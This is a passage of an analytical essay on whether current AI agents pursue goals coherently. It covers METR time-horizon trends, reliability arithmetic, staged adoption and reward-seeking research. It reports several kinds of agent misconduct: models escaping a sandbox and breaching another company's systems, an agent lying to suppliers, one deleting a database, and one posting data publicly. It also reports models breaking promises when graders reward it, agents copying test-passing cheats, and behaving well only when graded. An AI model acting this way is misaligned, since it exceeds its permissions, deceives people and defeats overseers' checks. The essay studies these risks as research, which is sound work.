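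This report is weak evidence about goals, because staff accounts of internal tests are hard to assess from outside and a model can be hard to control simply because it is erratic. But it is a good reason not to assume that the products on sale are the most capable systems that exist. The delay before release can be short, as when OpenAI restricted Astra in early August and put it on the market in early September. If companies do start keeping their strongest models for themselves, products could lag much further behind those models, and outsiders who rely on products as evidence would have trouble knowing by how much.

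## The reply that reliability is improving quickly

Premise 4 is that the gap between what agents can do in tests and what people can trust them to do every time is closing slowly. People who disagree usually point to a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The chart shows the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. That length has been doubling every few months. If agents are becoming reliable at anything like that speed, an argument from this year's failures will soon be out of date. But the chart doesn't measure reliability directly, so working out what it implies about reliability takes some arithmetic.

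### Measuring agents by the length of a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task several times. They succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

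success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its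 failures were therefore like those of agent A, which fails the same requests every time, rather than those of agent B, which fails at random.

In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues' explanation for this growth is close to the opposite of premise 4. They attributed it mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

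### The newest figures

Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. By March she had joined METR and published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026).

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure presumably refers to tasks that models complete 50% of the time,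 and the tasks they complete 80% of the time are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online summary from October, cites a METR report that put some models at 16 hours or more for 50% success and at three to four hours for 80%. It gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In March the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that leaving out the few public tasks cut that model's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Agents also cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

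The trend is more secure than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested, and it could change the doubling time too.

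Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth somewhat less impressive, but the leading agents passed 30 minutes long ago, and beyond that point difficulty rises fairly steadily with length.

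### A half-life for agents

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it from the 50% horizon. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Survival analysts, who study how long things last before they fail, call this chance the hazard. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard too, which is why they have a half-life, and on this model an agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, T50:

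success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

Suppose T50 is 10 hours, meaning the agent completes a 10-hour task half the time. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/10). This equals 0.8 when t is 10 × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon is 10 × log₂(1/0.99), or 0.145 hours, so a user who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred can trust the agent only with tasks of about 9 minutes or less. The 99.9% horizon is 52 seconds.

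The model also explains why an agent with a one-day horizon is less likely to complete two days' work, even when that is just one day's work done twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. The same compounding explains why an agent that gets 95% of its steps right can still fail a third of its flight changes.

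The model is more encouraging for a task of fixed length. A six-minute task is a hundredth of a ten-hour half-life, so the agent fails it about 0.7% of the time. If the half-life grows to 100 hours, it fails about 0.07% of the time. A tenfold cut in failures therefore requires a tenfold longer half-life, or 3.3 doublings, which takes about 13 months at four months per doubling. Ord used the seven-month doubling time of early 2025 and got about two years for each extra nine of reliability.

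### Testing the constant hazard

When Ord proposed the model, it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error.

The half-life model fits later data less well. A half-life of 12 hours would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve put it at just over one hour. Part of the discrepancy comes from the curve, because a few failures on very easy tasks make it much flatter. When METR assumed that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one.

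OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work also doesn't fit the model. In October, agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so the squaring rule predicts about 21% for tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. Researchers may delegate a different mix of long tasks, but agents also exceeded the prediction in March, completing 13% when the rule predicted 5%.

Other researchers have fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/T50)^κ). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the success rate falls steeply at first as tasks get longer, then more gently than Ord's model predicts. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Hamilton found κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that AI agents "probably don't have a constant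 hazard rate."

κ matters a great deal to anyone who needs a dependable agent. The table shows the horizons of an agent with a T50 of 10 hours. It also shows how long it would take to cut the agent's failures on a short task tenfold if its horizon doubled every four months and κ stayed the same.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Time to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 13 months |
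| 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | 15 months |
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 22 months |

Zhao shows that a κ below 1 can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they go on with a task, because the curve compares different tasks and some are harder than others. Evidence that agents did become less likely to fail would support the view that they hold on to their goals. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. An agent that survives the first ten hours therefore seems nearly safe, but the success rate falls so little only because almost all the tasks it completes at either length are of the easy kind. Its hazard stays constant throughout every task.

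The hazard could even be rising within each task. To test this, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a bigger drop on longer chains. The main cause was apparently that the models had to find the right numbers in longer lists when the tasks were longer.

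Ord's model assumes that an hour's work is equally hard whether it is the whole job or the first hour of a ten-hour one, but that assumption failed in this experiment. The models were small and the task was artificial, so the result may not apply to a commercial coding agent. Still, the experiment illustrates how a system can lose accuracy on a long task without losing its goal, since looking up the wrong number in a longer list is a failure of skill.

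### How a fast trend and a slow one can both hold

The Princeton team found only a small improvement in agents' reliability over 24 months, during which METR's time horizons doubled five or six times. The two findings don't conflict, because reliability and time horizon are different quantities.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and we test it repeatedly on a one-hour task and a ten-hour task. It succeeds at the short task half the time, so its outcome consistency on that task is 0. It nearly always fails the long one, so its consistency on that task is almost 1. The average is about 0.5. A year later, a new model has a half-life of ten hours. It succeeds at the short task 93% of the time, for a consistency of 0.75, and at the long task half the time, for a consistency of 0. Its average consistency is about 0.38, lower than the old model's, even though it is much better at both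 tasks.

METR's horizon measures accuracy across tasks of different lengths, while the Princeton measures are designed to exclude accuracy. When an agent goes from always failing a task to always completing it, its horizon rises but its consistency stays the same. The tests also covered different work. In METR's software tasks, an agent can often run its code, see an error message and try again. In the mock airline, a wrong booking goes straight into the database, and on the open web an agent gets no signal that it has read the wrong page.

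METR says that the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, which gives each side some support. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, agents are quickly becoming more dependable at any given task. But the ratio between the two stays about the same, so there is always a band of longer tasks that agents can do only some of the time. An airline that only needs agents to change flights will see them become more reliable, while a laboratory that keeps giving its agents the hardest work they can manage will find them about as erratic as ever. Much of the public's impression of agents comes from people who use them as the laboratory does.

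Repeated runs give another estimate of how far reliability lags behind capability. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Averaged over models, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, a lag of only five months if horizons double every four months. However, an airline would want much better than an even chance of four successes in a row.

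### How long a nine takes

Andrej Karpathy and the Princeton researchers expect each tenfold cut in failures, or extra "nine" of reliability, to be about as hard as the one before. This is consistent with Ord's original model, in which every nine takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. But the estimates of how long each nine takes differ. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla work out to 20 to 30 months each, while a constant hazard rate and a four-month doubling time give 13 months.

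The shape of the curve matters as much as the doubling time. If the hazard is constant, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, about what the newest figures suggest, succeeds at a one-hour task 98.3% of the time, and agents would reach 99.9% in about 16 months. With a κ of 0.6, the success rate is only 93%, and reaching 99.9% would take about three and a half years. The Princeton team wants 99.9% to 99.999% reliability before agents do high-stakes work unsupervised. Agents would reach the bottom of that range in 2028 by the first calculation and in 2030 by the second. Both calculations assume that the trend continues and that the work resembles METR's tasks.

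Premise 4 may thus be right about the last few nines of reliability but wrong about nearly everything before them. The last few nines matter least to the argument about agency. If a person got 93% of one-hour jobs right, nobody would conclude from the other 7% that they were far from pursuing goals coherently.

### Proofs that took weeks

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents did the work in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026). The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*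 (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

By Ord's formula, if such a project would take a skilled person 10,000 hours and the agent's half-life is 40 hours, the chance of success is 2^(−250), which is effectively zero. The formula fails here because it assumes that one mistake ruins the task. In a formal proof, a mistake does little harm, because the proof-checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow. Suppose an agent has only an even chance of proving a given lemma, one of the small results that make up a large proof. If it makes ten independent attempts at each lemma, at least one will succeed for all but about one lemma in a thousand, and the checker will identify it.

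Unreliable agents can do very reliable work when something catches their errors, so premise 1 can be true of each agent while the project as a whole succeeds. This weakens premise 4, at least where such checks exist, because a company doesn't have to wait for each agent's error rate to fall tenfold.

The projects are harder to interpret as evidence about goals. Dozens of agents worked towards one theorem for more than three weeks, but much of that persistence could have come from the staff and the software that assigned the lemmas. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them side by side. A large proof is somewhere between a set of separate problems and a single long task. Its lemmas depend on one another, and a poor choice of definition early on can cause trouble weeks later, so someone or something has to keep track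 of the whole proof. If the agents did most of that, the projects are strong evidence of sustained goal pursuit, but if the human directors did, each agent may have needed to hold a goal only long enough to prove a lemma.

### Work without an answer key

Sceptics accept the proofs but reply that they are the best possible case. Reinforcement learning works well where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to use where it takes months to find out whether the work was good. Agents might therefore become reliable quickly in work that software can check and more slowly in work that takes months to judge.

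METR's November update gives this some support. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks included designing evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and said the results didn't surprise him, though he wanted much more work on the question. The results fit his own team's experiment, in which agents failed to produce an acceptable research paper.

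Models seem particularly weak at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) and found scores close to chance, with one below it.

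The test is small, however. If a model answers each pair once, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below half may be bad luck. The human figure is much higher, but it also reflects how often experts disagree about what makes a good proposal.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a very different result in *TasteVal*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments, a separate coding agent (the same in every case) ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, faster than METR's horizons have.

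Both tests are about research taste, so the sceptic can't explain the difference by calling one of them routine. Feedback may explain it better. In TasteVal the model could see how one experiment turned out before choosing the next, and the tasks must have had some measurable result, or nobody could have calculated its efficiency. In TASTE it had to judge an idea on paper. If that is the reason, "open-ended" is the wrong word for what agents find hard, because they can cope with choosing their own route as long as they keep getting feedback on their progress. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought all purposeful behaviour needs feedback of this kind, and people also tend to drift without it.

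Ordinary work at the laboratories also tests how well METR's trend generalizes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report from internal use. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

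Naam is right that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and METR says the same. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The METR figures are converted from other benchmark scores, not taken from METR's own tests of those models. OpenAI's figures depend on whether a person stepped in, and people step in for many reasons besides failure. Some of the tasks may also be impossible. If one in ten is, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

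The choice of 80% matters too, because OpenAI's agents improved quickly at lower success rates. In October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a larger share than they had completed of two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could do at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. An agent with a flat curve can improve quickly at middling success rates but slowly at the high rates that users care about.

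### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, replied to "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of that paper's theses, including the claim that safety limits the speed of progress. It doesn't deny that the agents of the time were unreliable. It mainly argues that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that claims about what AI can't do will then stop mattering.

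Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because of safety. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The limit is therefore how much data a machine needs to learn something, which developers can reduce. The comparison is slightly too optimistic about machines, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. But it does show that driving itself doesn't require two decades of practice. If an agent could learn from ten wrong bookings instead of ten thousand, the harm done while learning would no longer be much of an obstacle.

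The reply also argues that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, set the pace of adoption. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an update, a day or two before the reply was written. Millions of people kept using it for facts afterwards. The example is effective against the view that safety worries will keep AI out of use for decades. But it doesn't answer premise 4, because people's willingness to use an unreliable product doesn't make the product more reliable.

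The group has since become more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

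If progress doubled in speed again and horizons kept pace, each additional nine of reliability on a short task would take six or seven months instead of 13. However, the current doubling time already includes whatever help AI has given so far, so this speed-up would have to be in addition to that. It would also have to extend to the work that is hardest for agents, and a superhuman researcher would presumably need to tell a good research proposal from a bad one.

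## Whether weak agency today means low risk

Even if today's agents hold their goals weakly, the sceptic needs further assumptions to conclude that arguments for catastrophe don't apply to them. One is that only a coherent goal pursuer could cause a catastrophe. Another is that companies would notice a dangerous system before trusting it with anything important. For the conclusion to hold for more than a year or two, the sceptic must also assume that making agents more reliable won't make them more coherent.

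### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known argument that coherence is dangerous is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A maximiser in the strict sense assigns a value, or utility, to every possible outcome. It always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

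Suppose the system's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If it does its job, it will make a million. If it tries to seize a steelworks, it has a 1% chance of making a billion and a 99% chance that its owners will shut it down before it makes any. The attempt is worth 10 million paperclips in expectation, so the system tries. The same kind of calculation favours disabling the off switch first. None of this requires hostility towards its owners, because more paperclips always increase its utility and almost anything the owners have could be turned into paperclips.

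In a 2022 essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that a system can be goal-directed without being a utility maximiser, and called such a system a "pseudo-agent". Every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, since perfect maximising would take an impossible amount of calculation, but some are much closer to maximisers than others. A weak pseudo-agent could be little more than a huge collection of reflexes, such as picking up any cup it finds on the floor. It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to get houses tidied, and it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

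Grace's distinction concerns how many of the available routes to a goal a system will find and take, which a failure rate doesn't measure. The distinction helps the sceptic, because a weak pseudo-agent would never consider the steelworks, but some commercial agents do find new routes. When an upload failed, Anthropic's agent tried to publish its report on a public site instead. Opus 5.5 invented a rival quote to get cheaper soda.

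How long a system has to hold a goal also depends on how quickly it can do harm. Taking over the world's steel might require decades of steady purpose. The OpenAI models that escaped from a sandbox in July evidently didn't need that long to breach another company's systems. If an agent can do serious damage in the few days it keeps a goal, it doesn't matter much that it would have dropped the goal by the following month.

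### Harm without a coherent goal

Some catastrophes wouldn't require the AI system to have a lasting goal. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a vast scale. They think letting one company's agent control that many devices is a bigger problem than the accident. Hägele and colleagues also expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents. On this view, unreliability is a reason to worry, because an agent that fails more often causes more accidents.

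People can also supply the goal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employee. The attacker's own software finds the target, prompts a model to write a persuasive email, and uses any password the employee sends back. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An agent that retains nothing after ten minutes is good enough for such an attack, because the attacker keeps track of the plan.

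Accidents tend to be easier to stop and repair than harm caused by an agent pursuing a goal. Jason Lemkin restored his database after Replit's agent deleted it. An agent with a persistent goal of destroying the data would have looked for the backups too. If today's agents have weak goals, there is good reason to expect their failures to be easier to reverse, though some accidents are irreversible.

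### Screening by staged adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip maximiser doesn't depend on agents being weak. They imagine a robot that has to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Companies give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a system that interpreted commands too literally would fail long before anyone gave it control of anything important.

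Staged adoption is a sensible way to find failures that occur regardless of the stakes. If an agent completes 3,000 small jobs without a serious failure, its owner can be about 95% confident that it fails seriously in fewer than one such job in a thousand. But this is weak evidence about large jobs if the agent behaves differently when more is at stake. An agent that understood that small thefts would get it shut down might behave perfectly in all 3,000 small jobs and still seize a steelworks when it had the chance.

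The screen can also fail without deception. Summer Yue's email agent worked in a trial on a small test inbox but failed on her real one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar failure in a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

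Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that safety evaluations already look for it. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect lies. If a deceptive system gets through, it still faces the controls that institutions place on important decisions, such as financial checks and safety regulations.

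These layers work better together if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each catch 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. If every attempt that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, one in ten gets through. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) argues that penalising the misbehaviour a monitor catches can leave behind the kinds the monitor is less likely to detect. The best of Narayanan and Kapoor's layers are therefore probably those that don't rely on detection. For example, an agent that can't transfer more than $500 can't steal a million dollars in one transaction, even if it deceives every monitor.

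Weak agency makes one version of this problem less likely. A system that waits for a chance to act on a hidden goal has to keep that goal through months of ordinary work, which current agents probably can't do. But a system could also pass every stage by behaving well whenever it thinks it is being graded, which doesn't require keeping a hidden goal for months.

Staged adoption also reduces risk only if companies follow the stages. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, though they expect the risks to discourage this. AI companies are a harder case because they use new models in their own research before customers have tried them, so a model's first job may be one of its most consequential.

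### Whether dependable agents become maximisers

A customer who pays for a day of unattended work wants an agent that keeps pursuing the request all day, finds another way when a tool fails and doesn't lose track of a conversation. Philosophers treat this kind of persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the market as a form of selection, in which customers give the next job to whichever agent completed the last one. Developers who respond to this pressure will try to eliminate weak agency.

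Outside checks, such as proof-checking software, can make agents' work dependable even if the agents get no better at holding goals. But somebody has to design the checks, and customers want general-purpose agents partly to avoid doing that themselves.

People disagree about whether agents that hold goals well must also come to resemble maximisers. The argument that they must is based on the waste that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a flight-booking agent prefers Thursday to Tuesday, Friday to Thursday and Tuesday to Friday, and will pay $10 for each change it prefers. If it starts with a Tuesday flight, after three changes it is back on Tuesday and $30 poorer. Under some standard assumptions, an agent that can never lose money in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. On this argument, training agents not to waste effort brings them closer to maximisers.

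Grace doubts that the process has to produce a maximiser. An agent that notices a cycle in its preferences might change one of them and create a new cycle, so fixing inconsistencies one at a time doesn't guarantee progress. She also thinks customers would often prefer tamer agents, as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the firm's interests in unexpected ways. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal is disastrous, then an agent partway to becoming one should cause enough trouble to put buyers off.

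Grace's commercial argument is persuasive when an agent's misconduct would harm the customer. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying. But Opus 5.5 lied to its suppliers, and a shop owner might not mind if those lies lowered the price the shop paid for soda. As Grace recognises, customers have much less reason to reject an agent whose misconduct harms someone else.

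Coherently pursuing a small goal is also much safer than coherently pursuing a large one. An agent could pursue "move this passenger to a Thursday flight for at most $50" with perfect consistency, then stop, without ever seeking resources the task didn't need. The danger comes from goals that have no natural end or that nobody intended.

### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can give a model an aim that nobody chose. One possible aim is to get a high score from whatever grades the model's work, which is called reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

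Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models side with the grader or with users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each comparison, they made two copies of one version and trained each on about 9,000 invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents implied, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If each copy then uses the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

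Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So the later versions hadn't simply become more easily influenced by the documents.

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The last version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they implied the reverse. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage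 points and the late version's by 78.

This result shows how an agent could seem erratic while pursuing a single goal. If the late version held each belief half the time, it would break about 48% of its promises. Someone who only counted broken promises would think it broke them at random, even though its attention to the grader would explain most of the variation.

Several facts limit what we can conclude. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. No customer ever used these versions of o3. To check their method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party. The model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the experiment showed no such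 effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Reward-seeking may also be a fairly short-lived goal, because a model that seeks a high score for its own sake has achieved its aim once it gets one. But Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from retraining it, and their test can't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that systems with this drive will arise.

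### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, but a trait became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that never appeared couldn't spread.

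In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about such changes are still qualitative, and the researchers want to make them testable. One example is the hypothesis, in the online post *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

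A simplified example shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model usually does a task in the ordinary way (weight 1), sometimes uses a trick that works only in that kind of task (weight 0.01), and very rarely works out what the grader rewards (weight 0.0001). The probability of each strategy is its share of the total weight. Each of 1,000 rounds of training raises by 1% the weight of every strategy that beats the ordinary way, so a strategy that does so in every round ends up with about 21,000 times its original weight.

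With only one kind of task, the weights of the trick and reward-seeking both grow 21,000-fold, to about 210 and 2.1 respectively, so the model nearly always uses the trick. If there are instead 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick and ten rounds, each trick's weight grows by only about 10%, because it benefits from only ten rounds. Reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000, so its weight still reaches about 2.1 and the model chooses it about two thirds of the time.

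In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Varied training is also an obvious remedy for brittle agency. If the toy result holds for real models, developers who use this remedy could make agents more inclined to please graders as well as more reliable.

Developers can act on such predictions, however. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how a behaviour will spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. The model's developers then used filters and changed the reward to reduce habits such as unnecessary formatting. Reward-seeking would be harder to filter out, because a motive is much harder to see than formatting. Training can also spread traits that developers want. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced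 an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour more broadly, but they got much weaker results on other models.

### Cheating that spreads

Testing an agent alone may reveal little about how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. They were instructed to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task, and not to write code solely to pass the tests.

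Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's work. Software marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the software had accepted a cheat, but when they came afterwards, 82% of agents cheated anyway.

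Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

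Some agents obey a rule when working alone but break it when working with other agents. This is good evidence of weak or brittle agency, because such agents don't hold the goal of obeying the rule very firmly. It is also a reason not to find weak agency reassuring. Incoherent agents could be expected to do only scattered damage if they failed independently, but these agents made one another fail in the same way.

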